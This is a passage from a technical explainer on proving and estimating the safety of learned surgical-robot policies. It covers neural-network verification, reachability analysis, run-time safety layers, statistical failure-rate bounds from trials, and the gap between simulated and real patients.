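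The remedy is to split the input range and repeat the calculation on each part.

| Range of x₂ | First ReLU at most | Second ReLU at most | Speed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two halves together contain every input, so one split proves the limit of 1.5. Splitting x₂ into ten equal slices would prove a limit of 1.1. Splitting x₁ at 0.5 would not have helped, because the upper half still gives a maximum of 2. Choosing where to split is much of the skill in writing a verifier.

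Plain intervals cannot prove a limit of exactly 1, however many slices x₂ is divided into. A verifier can prove this limit by splitting on the ReLUs, each of which is either active or outputs zero. The speed is at most 1 both when the two ReLUs are active, where it equals 2x₁ − 1, and when only one is. This method is exact but can be slow, because two ReLUs give at most four cases while 64 give up to 18 billion billion.

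### A proof and a percentage

This network can exceed a limit of 0.8 mm/s, since x₁ = 1 gives a speed of 1 mm/s. A verifier would give the same result whether one input in a billion broke the limit or half of them did. Researchers therefore sometimes also measure the fraction of the input region where the network exceeds the limit, which is 11% here.

As with any violation rate, the probability of a violation in use can differ from this 11% because it depends on which inputs the robot encounters. The network breaks the limit for every input with x₁ above 0.9 and for none with x₁ below 0.8. A rate of exactly zero proves that the property holds throughout the region, while any higher rate disproves it and shows how much of the region is affected.

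### Tissue retraction in 2021

The tissue-retraction policy whose violation rates Pore and colleagues reported takes only eight numbers as input, six of which are the coordinates of the tool and its current target. Along each axis, the policy can move the tool 0.5 mm forward, 0.5 mm back or not at all.

They trained it with proximal policy optimisation for about 1.6 million steps. The reward increased as the tool approached the tumour and, once it had gripped the fat, as it approached the fat's target position. The reward function penalised leaving a cylindrical safe workspace or touching an organ. Each of eleven properties, five for the approach and six for lifting, covered one side of the workspace.

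The verifier used interval propagation to find the range of possible scores for the forbidden move and for the alternatives in each part of the input region. If the ranges didn't overlap, it classed that part as safe or violating. Otherwise, it split the part and checked again. The violation rate was the share of the input region classed as violating.

| Limit | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
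|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (side of the spine) | 91.4% | 24.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Approach, lower z | 61.5% | 9.4% |
| Approach, upper z | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, lower x | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, upper x | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, lower y | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Each of the other four | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The penalties helped a great deal. They barely affected the task, with an average visible share of the tumour of 0.41 with them and 0.42 without. But the policy failed two of the eleven properties, including the one for the spine. Four of the nine violation rates of 0.0% also appeared without penalties. The published rates have one decimal place, so readers can't tell from 0.0% alone whether the violating share is zero, which would be a proof, or just very small.

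A result for one version of a network doesn't apply to another. Halfway through training, the policy trained with penalties had an average violation rate of 39%, compared with 27% for the finished policy trained without them.

The choice of inputs makes the rates harder to interpret. One input is the distance between tool and target, which can be calculated from their coordinates, but the verifier treats all the inputs as independent. The region it checks therefore includes impossible combinations, such as a tool that is both at its target and far from it. Some of the violating inputs may be impossible too.

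Pore and colleagues ran no trials on a robot. They planned to move to artificial tissue and a real robotic system later.

### Colonoscopy in 2023

Several of the same researchers then used verification to choose between policies. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues simulated a camera capsule, 36 mm long and 14 mm wide, travelling through a soft model of the colon. The capsule moves forward at a constant 3 mm/s, and the policy decides only whether to turn up, down, left or right, or go straight.

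The software divides each camera image into a four-by-four grid of squares and gives the policy only the average brightness of each square, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearby colon wall reflects the capsule's light, so a bright edge usually means the wall is close on that side. Each of four safety properties covers one side of the image. If the squares along that side have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the others are between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not turn the capsule towards the bright side.

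Corsi and colleagues compared ordinary proximal policy optimisation with a Lagrangian version that limited the average number of time steps in contact with the wall. They used a verifier called VeriNet to check the 300 best policies from each method.

| Forbidden turn | Ordinary policies with a violation | Constrained policies with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Down | 246 of 300 | 198 of 300 |
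| Left | 80 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
| Right | 167 of 300 | 161 of 300 |

Three constrained policies satisfied all four properties, and none of the ordinary ones did. This difference would not have shown up in the success rates, because both methods reached the end of the colon in every model. In one example, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 turned a safe choice into a forbidden one.

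These yes-or-no results don't show how much of the region each failing policy got wrong. For the three that passed, they are stronger than a low violation rate, because a correct proof covers every input in the region. It also rules out the possibility that these three passed by luck, which would be a concern if they had been picked from 300 policies after only a few test runs.

The four properties cover only a narrow region of inputs. An image with one square at a brightness of 0.7 falls outside all of them, and so does an image that is bright along two edges, as it might be at a sharp bend. The properties also don't require the capsule to avoid the wall, so a policy that always went straight would satisfy all four and still hit the wall at the first bend. Corsi and colleagues worked only in simulation and left real robots, changes in lighting, fluids and polyps to future work.

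### Work since then

The nearest surgical successor from 2025 or 2026 appears to be *SSP*, which relies on a run-time filter instead of a proof about the policy. The network it uses to predict the tool's movement has a single hidden layer of 64 units, which is small for modern verifiers. But a verifier could establish only what that network predicts, not how far the predictions are from the real arm's movement, which is the error the filter has to allow for.

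Outside surgery, *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) sorts unsafe outputs by severity, so that a verifier can prove that a network makes only the milder mistakes. The paper tests this on a simulated task in which a robot cooperates with a person. For the retraction arm, a developer could separate commands that move it slowly towards the vessel from commands that move it there suddenly and fast. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, combines constrained training with verification, much as the colonoscopy study did.

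Other methods locate the violating inputs as well as measuring their share, which is even harder than finding a single counterexample. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance network. An approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a method with only probabilistic guarantees found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds. On a simulated Moon lander, the approximate methods found only about three-quarters of the unsafe region. A developer could use the located inputs to decide where to retrain the policy, but would have to treat any unmapped inputs as possibly unsafe.

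### From one decision to five minutes

The proofs for the retraction and colonoscopy policies each concern a single decision. Marzari and colleagues warn that small errors can add up over a long run and cause a violation even if the policy behaves well at every step. *Closed-loop reachability* tries to cover the whole run:

1. Start with the set of all possible starting states.
2. Calculate limits on every command the network could give in those states.
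3. Use a model of the robot and its surroundings to calculate limits on every state that could follow.
4. Repeat from the new set of states.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for that number of decisions, provided that the model is correct. Proofs that cover a sequence of decisions therefore require a model of the tissue, which proofs about single decisions do not.

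The calculated sets also tend to grow faster than the real ones. Suppose the retraction arm starts 2 to 3 mm from its distance limit and the policy always moves it a tenth of the remaining distance, so it never reaches the limit. After one decision the arm is between 1.8 and 2.7 mm away, but plain intervals give 1.7 to 2.8 mm, because they combine the shortest distance with the largest move. After nine decisions, less than half a second into a five-minute procedure, the calculated range includes distances beyond the limit and the proof fails.

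Better tools track how the command depends on the state, which slows this growth. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites several, including Verisig and ReachNN. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that another tool, CORA, can check whether a network keeps a car at a safe distance over a set period. But the sets still become looser over longer periods, and splitting them takes more computation.

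A *learned certificate* avoids following the robot step by step. Developers train a second network, h, which assigns a number to every state, and a verifier then tries to prove three things:

- h is zero or more in every starting state.
- h is below zero in every unsafe state.
- Whenever h is zero or more, the policy's action leads to a state where h is again zero or more.

If all three hold, the robot never reaches an unsafe state, however many decisions it makes. The verifier has to check only one step, but for every state where h is zero or more, and it again needs a model to predict the next state. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates move the work of verification elsewhere but do not remove it.

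The field has no standard benchmarks for behaviour over time, so it is hard to say how large a system these methods can handle. As a rough guide, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes ten state variables as a size at which earlier provably safe learning methods struggle or become impractical. Modelling a flap of tissue takes far more than ten variables.

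### Camera images and sensing errors

A verifier can't prove a property of the network without a definition of the inputs that property covers, and nobody can write down exactly which images show a vessel that is too close. The same vessel looks different under different lighting, from another angle or through a film of blood.

Verifiers for image networks often start from a single image and prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof covers slight noise in that image but not the images from the next patient, which differ from it by far more.

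The number of inputs is another obstacle. Halving the range of each of the colonoscopy policy's 16 inputs divides the input space into 65,536 parts. Doing the same for an image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a number of parts with more than 3,000 digits. Verifiers avoid most of these splits by calculating tighter bounds, but Corsi and colleagues still reduced the image to 16 numbers, partly to make verification easier.

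A developer can also use two networks, one to estimate the distance to the vessel from the image and another to choose the action from that distance. The second network is much easier to verify. To allow for errors of up to 3 mm in the estimate, the proof has to cover every estimated distance below 8 mm instead of 5 mm. The 3 mm error bound has to come from tests of the first network, so the overall claim is no more reliable than those tests.

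Because sensors show only part of the state, some policies keep a memory of earlier readings. A verifier must consider every memory the policy could have when a new reading arrives. If it includes memories that no real sequence of readings could produce, it may report violations that can't happen. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field.

### The verified network and the deployed one

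A proof applies to the network in the verifier's file, but the robot may run a slightly different one. Engineers often round a network's numbers to fit it onto a small chip. Suppose that rounding changes the multiplier of x₁ in the small example from 1 to 1.01 in both ReLUs. The maximum speed rises from 1 to 1.02 mm/s, so the network on the chip breaks the 1 mm/s limit proved for the original, though it still meets the 1.5 mm/s limit.

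Even without deliberate rounding, two programs can calculate different outputs from the same network. In the 2025 verification competition, some tools submitted counterexamples whose outputs differed from those of the standard software for running the networks. The organisers discarded the tools' outputs and recalculated them. PyRAT, one of the seven tools that took part to the end, allows for such rounding errors in its calculations, according to its developers.

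The guarantee also depends on how the robot picks an action. Pore and colleagues verified whether a forbidden move could get the highest score, but they mention that the policy picks the highest-scoring move only "with some stochasticity". If the forbidden move has a probability of 10% and another has 60%, the property holds, but a robot that samples moves with these probabilities still makes the forbidden move one time in ten. The developer has to switch off this randomness before using the policy, or prove an upper limit on the forbidden move's probability.

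Verifiers can also have bugs. In the competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When tools gave different answers, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if the tool produced a valid counterexample. A developer can guard against a faulty proof by running two verifiers written by different teams, although both could make the same mistake. The easiest precaution is to verify the exact file that the robot will load, using the same arithmetic as the robot, and to repeat the proof after every change.

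### The cost of larger networks

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Practical tools do much better on many networks. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, replaces plain intervals with straight-line bounds, which keep some of the relationships between units that intervals lose. It splits the problem only where these bounds are too loose, and runs the calculation on graphics processors. In tests by Marzari and colleagues on small simulated control tasks, tools of this kind scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

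Such tools now accept many types of network, including transformers. But the competition allowed up to six hours for each set of problems, and a tool that accepts a network may still not finish the proof. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that simulated tests scale more easily to complex systems, but that their conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled situations represent real use. A developer who turns to sampling because a proof is too slow gets a statistical bound instead of a formal guarantee.

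### Provably safe, scalable reinforcement learning

Yun and colleagues avoid verifying the policy's network at all. Their method, PS2-RL, surrounds it with software that always keeps a safe way back:

1. An engineer finds a small region of states near a point of balance and a simple controller that provably keeps the robot there.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach this region without breaking a limit. It earns βᴺ for arriving after N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and nothing if it fails, so it learns to arrive quickly.
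3. At every decision, the software simulates the backup policy from the current state and works out which commands would keep a safe return possible.
4. A final layer replaces the main policy's command with the nearest of these safe commands.

Nobody has to verify the backup policy, because if it can't return the robot safely from some state, the simulation shows this and the software doesn't count that state as safe. A better backup policy gives the robot more room to work in. By the theorem, a robot that starts with a safe return available never breaks its limits, whatever the main policy proposes. The method resembles the recovery-based shield of Goodall and Belardinelli, except that the backup policy is learned and the equations of motion are known.

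Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated robots whose instructions deliberately led them past their limits. A wheeled robot with three state variables was told to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to each side, but had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre. A drone with ten state variables was told to fly a vertical loop 3.5 m high, but had to stay under a 3 m ceiling. The table gives the share of 10,000 runs without a violation and the typical distance from the instructed path.

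| Method | Wheeled robot: safe runs | Error | Drone: safe runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

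The learned backup improved performance without reducing safety. The safety came entirely from the final layer. When Yun and colleagues removed this layer from the trained drone, no run was safe. When they added it only after training, every run was safe, but the drone followed its path 41–45% less accurately than one trained with it.

The drone's software needed 0.62 milliseconds per decision, a small part of the 50 milliseconds available to the retraction arm. Simulating the return takes computation that grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. This is much slower than exponential growth, but going from 10 variables to 300 would still multiply that computation by about 27,000.

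The guarantee requires equations that predict exactly how the robot will move, with no randomness. The simulated robots obeyed the same equations that the safety layer used, so their perfect record is no evidence about a robot that those equations describe slightly inaccurately. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware, and they leave uncertain dynamics and limits that depend on cameras to future work.

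The retraction arm would fail at the first step because it has no point of balance comparable to a drone's hover. While it is holding tissue, neither freezing nor letting go is reliably safe. The developer would first have to find a way of holding the flap that stays safe through every breath, and use a model of the tissue to prove that it does.

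## Estimating failure rates from tests

A proof about the retraction arm's network can't cover how a patient's tissue responds, so the developer also has to run the arm and count failures. That count gives a statistical bound on the failure rate in untested cases. The bound is easy to calculate but valid only if the developer chose, ran and judged the trials correctly.

### From a clean record to a bound

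Suppose the arm injures a patient with probability p in every procedure, and the procedures are independent. The probability of n procedures without an injury is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the injury rate were above the bound, the arm would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing all n procedures without an injury, so the developer rejects those rates. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

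| Trials, all without failure | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence level means that developers who use this method on many robots will set the bound below the true failure rate at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular arm's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound. That claim would require an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test.

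If failures occur, the developer uses the probability of seeing that many or fewer. With one failure in n trials, the bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

To show at most one injury per 1,000 procedures, the developer needs 2,995 trials with no injuries or about 4,740 with one. Running the arm for 2,995 trials would take about 250 hours, plus the time to prepare fresh tissue for each trial.

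An arm that meets the safety requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is one injury in 2,000 procedures, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of injuring someone at least once in 2,995 trials. To have a 95% chance of causing no injuries in those trials, it would need a true rate of about one in 60,000.

### Eight gallbladders

The imitation-learning system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in its test. Its failure rate on such gallbladders could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. A robot that fails one time in ten would succeed eight times in a row 43% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for a robot trained by reinforcement learning.

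Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the eight procedures were consecutive. This matters because a team that picks its best eight runs from a longer series can report a perfect score for a mediocre robot.

The success rate also covers only clipping and cutting, although ZME Science reported that the robot removed gallbladders. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the clip applier overshooting its target and, in another run, moving to clip both tubes when it should clip only one. The system's language-based planner corrected these mistakes, so a run could contain an error and still count as a success. Counting such runs as successes is reasonable for measuring whether the robot finishes its task, but the same errors might injure a living patient before the planner corrects them.

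Counting smaller steps doesn't improve the bound on failures per procedure. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same phase of surgery, divides it into 17 tasks. Eight clean procedures would then contain 136 clean tasks, which gives a bound of 2.2% per task if the tasks are independent. But a robot has to complete all 17 tasks in a row, so the bound per procedure is again 31%.

### Reinforcement learning on real robots

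In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*, Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2024) trained a tissue-retraction policy with proximal policy optimisation and tested it on a physical da Vinci Research Kit, where it had to grip a silicone sheet and pull it aside. With real camera images, it succeeded in 16 of 32 runs, from 16 start positions at two heights. In training, a run counted as a success once the gripper, holding the sheet, came within 3 mm of a set end point, regardless of the force on the sheet. On the real robot, the team had to stop some runs because of excessive stress on the sheet.

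*SimRetract* (2026) shows how much an estimated failure rate depends on what counts as success. Its robot learned from simulated demonstrations to take over a retractor from a surgeon, so it is another comparison case. It grasped the retractor in 45 of 50 real attempts but kept the tissue retracted during the handover in only 39. In the other six successful grasps, the surgeon would have lost some of the view.

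*ORBIT-Surgical* (2024), which introduces a surgical simulator, reports that a policy succeeded in 50% of 20 trials on a real robot. The researchers supplied the needle's position by hand, so none of the failures came from errors in locating the needle with a camera.

| Test on a real robot | Successes | Failure rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: clipping and cutting | 8 of 8 | 31% |
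| *SimRetract*: grasping the retractor | 45 of 50 | 20% |
| *SimRetract*: keeping the tissue retracted | 39 of 50 | 34% |
| Scheikl and colleagues: pulling the sheet aside | 16 of 32 | 65% |
| *ORBIT-Surgical*: task with a needle | 10 of 20 | 70% |

These limits apply to the rate of task failure, not the rate of injury. The ten runs in which the *SSP* study's filtered policy stayed out of a forbidden zone are closer to a safety test, because the outcome measured was violation of a safety property.

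A success percentage can't be used to bound the failure rate without the number of trials. The best result for cutting rope and suture on a real robot was a 97.5% success rate, which could mean 39 successes in 40 trials or 390 in 400. The failure rate could be as high as 11% in the first case and about 4% in the second.

### Do the trials represent the patients?

The randomness in a trained network's failures comes mainly from which patients it is used on. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes this point about software and its surroundings in general. A failure rate therefore depends on both the robot and its patients.

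Suppose the retraction arm injures 0.05% of ordinary patients and 1% of patients with scarring from earlier surgery. If 5% of the test cases have scarring, the overall injury rate in testing is just under 0.1%. In a hospital where 20% of patients have scarring, the same arm injures 0.24% of patients. The developer can correct for this difference only if they know about the scarring and test the arm on enough scarred tissue.

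Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no general way to predict how reliable software will be in one environment from tests in another. A simulator trial samples simulated patients, so further evidence is needed before its results can support a claim about real patients.

The surgeon is also part of the robot's environment. In the phantom tests reported in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, one surgeon worked with the autonomous system and with human assistants of three skill levels. Using the same surgeon made the comparison fairer, but a different surgeon might pull, cut or interrupt in ways the tests never included.

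### Are the trials independent?

Repeated trials on one specimen add much less evidence than trials on different specimens. Suppose one specimen in ten has a vessel that the arm always hits, and the arm never fails on the others. A developer who runs the arm 20 times on each of five specimens has a 59% chance of seeing no failure in 100 runs. Treating those runs as independent gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but the developer has tested only five independent cases, for which the bound is 45%.

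Most failures depend partly on the specimen and partly on chance. If m is the number of runs per specimen and ρ the correlation between runs on the same specimen, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a developer records 100 runs without a failure, 20 on each specimen, and the correlation between runs on the same specimen is 0.1, the test has about 34 effective trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to about 8%. With a correlation of 0.5, the test has fewer than ten effective trials. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count each specimen as one trial.

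ImitateCholec contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from only 34 pig specimens. These are training data, but a test with the same structure and no failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.017% if each demonstration counted as an independent trial, and 8.4% if each specimen did.

Guidewire tests raise the same difficulty. Karstensen, Ritter and colleagues tested a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning in the veins of a pig's liver (*Learning-based autonomous vascular guidewire navigation without human demonstration*, 2022). A team can send a wire to many branches of one liver, but every run shares that liver's friction, stiffness and layout.

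### Retraining and stopping

The bound applies to a frozen controller, one whose learned parameters no longer change. If the arm fails on trial 50, the developer retrains it, and it then succeeds 30 times, only those 30 trials count, because the earlier ones tested a different policy. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty repair can make software worse by an unlimited amount, and that a long run without failures afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Their point applies at least as strongly to a learned policy, because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour across all inputs.

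The stopping rule also matters. *Vascular geometry characterization for AI-based endovascular navigation*, a study of simulated guidewires, stopped training early if a policy reached 100% success in one of up to 20 periodic evaluations. If each evaluation consisted of 30 runs and every version of the policy had a true failure rate of 10%, any one version would have only a 4% chance of a perfect score, but the chance of at least one perfect score in 20 evaluations would be 58%.

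The study tested each finished policy in 20 further episodes, with new targets in the blood vessels the policy had trained on. If a policy succeeded in all 20, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate for targets in those vessels was below about 14%. The result would not bound its failure rate in another patient.

Extending a test after seeing a failure weakens the bound. Suppose a developer plans 2,995 trials but, after a single injury, decides to continue to 4,740, where one failure is allowed. Either plan alone would pass an arm that causes injury in one in 1,000 trials only 5% of the time. A developer who allows both will pass it about 7.6% of the time. Statisticians can design tests with several stopping points, but the developer has to choose those points before starting.

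Selection also happens between research groups. If ten groups each tested a robot with a 30% failure rate eight times, the chance that at least one group saw eight successes would be 45%. Shahid and colleagues found that surgical reinforcement-learning studies seldom report negative results and that most have no publicly registered plan. They also found that fewer than 20% of the studies gave results for several random seeds, the starting numbers that make each training run turn out differently. A developer who trains ten policies and publishes the best one needs to run a new test of that policy.

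### Failures that nobody notices

The failure rate that tests can rule out depends on how many injuries the examiners detect. If they miss half of all injuries, 2,995 trials without a recorded injury put an upper limit of about 0.2% on the true rate, instead of 0.1%. An examiner in the laboratory might miss every case of damage that appears days later, such as tissue that dies after losing its blood supply, and the trials would then give no limit on that kind of harm.

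Automatic checks have the same weakness. A program that detects contact from the vessel's estimated position will record no contact when the estimate is wrong, which is also when the arm is most likely to hit the vessel. The developer therefore needs an independent measurement, such as a dye test for leaks after each run.

### Searching for failures

Random trials are inefficient for finding rare failures. In a *failure search*, software or a test engineer looks for conditions that make the robot fail. For the retraction arm, the search could vary the stiffness of the flap, the depth of the vessel and the timing of the breath. It would measure how close the tip comes to the vessel and adjust these conditions to bring it closer. A second policy can learn to run the search through reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the first policy fail.

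A search for conditions that make the arm fail might produce 40 failures in 200 runs, but the arm's failure rate isn't 20%, because the conditions were chosen to cause failures. If all 40 came from a kind of scar that one patient in 2,000 has, and the arm failed on every such patient, those failures would account for a failure rate of 0.05% across all patients. Likewise, the number of violations that Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded to train their safety critic depends mostly on how hard they tried to cause violations.

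A search for failures that finds none doesn't put a bound on the failure rate, since it may have missed the cases where the arm fails. Searches are useful because the developer can study the failures they find and add them to the training. After retraining, the arm needs a new random test.

*Importance sampling* turns deliberately difficult tests back into a rate. The developer tests difficult cases more often than they occur and gives each failure a weight:

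weight = probability of the case in patients / probability of the case in the test

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a vessel in an unusual place, but 500 of 1,000 test runs use such a vessel. The arm fails in 50 of those 500 runs and in none of the 500 ordinary ones. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is one in 10,000.

That estimate is less precise than it looks, because the 500 runs without a failure on ordinary vessels only show that the failure rate there is below 0.6%, 60 times the estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed when the developer already knows where nearly all the failures are, and its weights are only as accurate as the data on how common each case is.

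Another method, *splitting*, breaks a rare failure into more common steps. The developer estimates the probability that the tip comes within 6 mm of the vessel, then the probability that it continues from there to 4 mm, and then to 2 mm. If each probability is one in ten, the estimated failure probability is their product, one in 1,000, and a few hundred runs per step may be enough to estimate it. The developer has to restart the arm repeatedly from the same intermediate states, which is easy in a simulator and almost impossible in tissue.

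### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether testing and repair could shorten the time required. In an earlier experiment on six programs, removing bugs had steadily lowered the failure rate. They extended this trend and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even assuming that the trend continued perfectly.

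Repairs bring diminishing returns because the most frequent faults appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A second, separately developed program doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones. For example, a layer of fat over a vessel could cause two networks to miss it. If each network misses one vessel in 1,000, the rate at which both miss the same vessel could stay close to one in 1,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

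Failure-rate targets for surgery are much less demanding than those for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini used robotic surgery as an example where a moderately dependable machine might reduce risk, because the human work it replaces is known to fail quite often. Testing for a failure rate of one in 1,000 is expensive but possible. To show that a robot matches the 0.014% rate of major vascular injuries in published gallbladder series, a developer would need about 21,400 independent trials without such an injury, which is more than most laboratories could run.

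Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and they reject some writers' reading of the argument as a fixed limit. They add that cheaper computing has made far longer tests possible. With longer simulated tests, the main doubts become whether the test software is realistic and whether it recognises every failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, goes further and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. He warns that, where they can, merely following a standard may cause them to miss ways of reducing risk.

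### Starting from a belief

In a Bayesian analysis, the developer starts with a *prior*, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. This directly gives a probability that the next procedure will fail, and the developer can include evidence from proofs, bench tests or similar robots.

For an observer who starts with a particular form of complete ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini derive

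Pr(no failure in the next t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free testing so far. If each gallbladder counts as one unit of testing, eight successes give an 89% chance that the ninth procedure succeeds, but only a 50% chance that the next eight all do. An observer without prior knowledge therefore gets little more from a small test than the zero-failure bound gives.

A strong prior can change the result a great deal. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* develops one option, which is to assign a probability to the software having no faults. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the arm never injures anyone under the covered conditions and assumes nothing about its injury rate otherwise. After 100 clean runs, the chance of an injury in the next procedure is at most about one in 2,600, compared with about one in 100 for the ignorant observer.

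The 90% then needs to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini regard good development practice as evidence that software is free of faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. A proof about the network could support the 90% for the property it covers, but for injuries in general it is hard to see what could justify such confidence in a learned policy that works near hidden vessels. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which would help developers decide how much to trust a proof.

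Leftover doubt can matter more than the claimed rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim and examine what follows when they are only partly confident. Say an expert is 95% confident that the arm injures no more than one patient in 1,000. In the worst case, the arm injures everyone if the expert is wrong. The chance of an injury is then

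0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5.1%

Nearly all of this risk comes from the 5% doubt, so halving the claimed failure rate without reducing the doubt would barely change it. The worst case is extreme, though, and a few successful trials would rule it out.

### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal prediction* sets a limit that the next case will probably respect. Suppose the developer runs the arm 99 times and records the largest error in each run's estimates of the distance to the vessel. Sorted by size, the 95th of these errors is 2.4 mm. If the next run is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds 2.4 mm is at most 5%. With n runs and a permitted probability α, the developer uses the error at rank

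(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The theorem holds for any network and any finite number of runs, as long as this rank is no higher than n. It requires *exchangeability*, meaning that all orders of the runs, including the new run, are equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this.

If the developer adds the 2.4 mm to an action filter's margin, the margin will be large enough in at least 95% of runs. Raising this to 99.9% requires at least 999 test runs, with the largest error used as the limit.

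The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set could produce a limit that 8% of future runs exceed. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future runs exceed the limit, the developer can set it at the largest error from 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. This is the same as the zero-failure calculation, with an error above the limit counted as a failure.

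Other finite-sample theorems limit averages. If the cost of each run lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true average is at most

average in the test + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 100 runs, the added term is 0.12. An arm that caused no injuries in 100 runs would get a limit of 12%, four times the exact bound, because the inequality must hold for every possible distribution of costs in that range.

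These guarantees fall between an empirical test and a worst-case proof. A conformal limit covers a stated share of cases from the same source as the sample, so it can hold for 95% of all patients but fail for most of those with scarring. The developer can calculate a separate limit for scarred patients with enough runs on scarred tissue.

The robot's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. Once the filter adds 2.4 mm to its margin, the arm takes different paths and the camera views the vessel from different angles, where its errors may be larger. The 99 runs with the old margin are no longer a sample of what the arm will do, so the developer has to freeze the system with the new margin in place and test it again.

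## Carrying evidence from the simulator to the patient

If the retraction arm completes a million independent simulated procedures without an injury, its developer can be 95% confident that its injury rate on simulated patients is below three in a million. The rate on real patients is

real rate = simulated rate + (real rate − simulated rate)

and more simulated runs reduce only the uncertainty in the first term. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of scarring that one patient in 200 has, and the arm tears a vessel in every such patient. The real rate is then at least 0.5%, more than 1,600 times the bound.

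The difference in brackets is the sim-to-real gap for injuries. A developer needs trials on real tissue or knowledge from outside the simulator to estimate its size.

### Where the gap comes from

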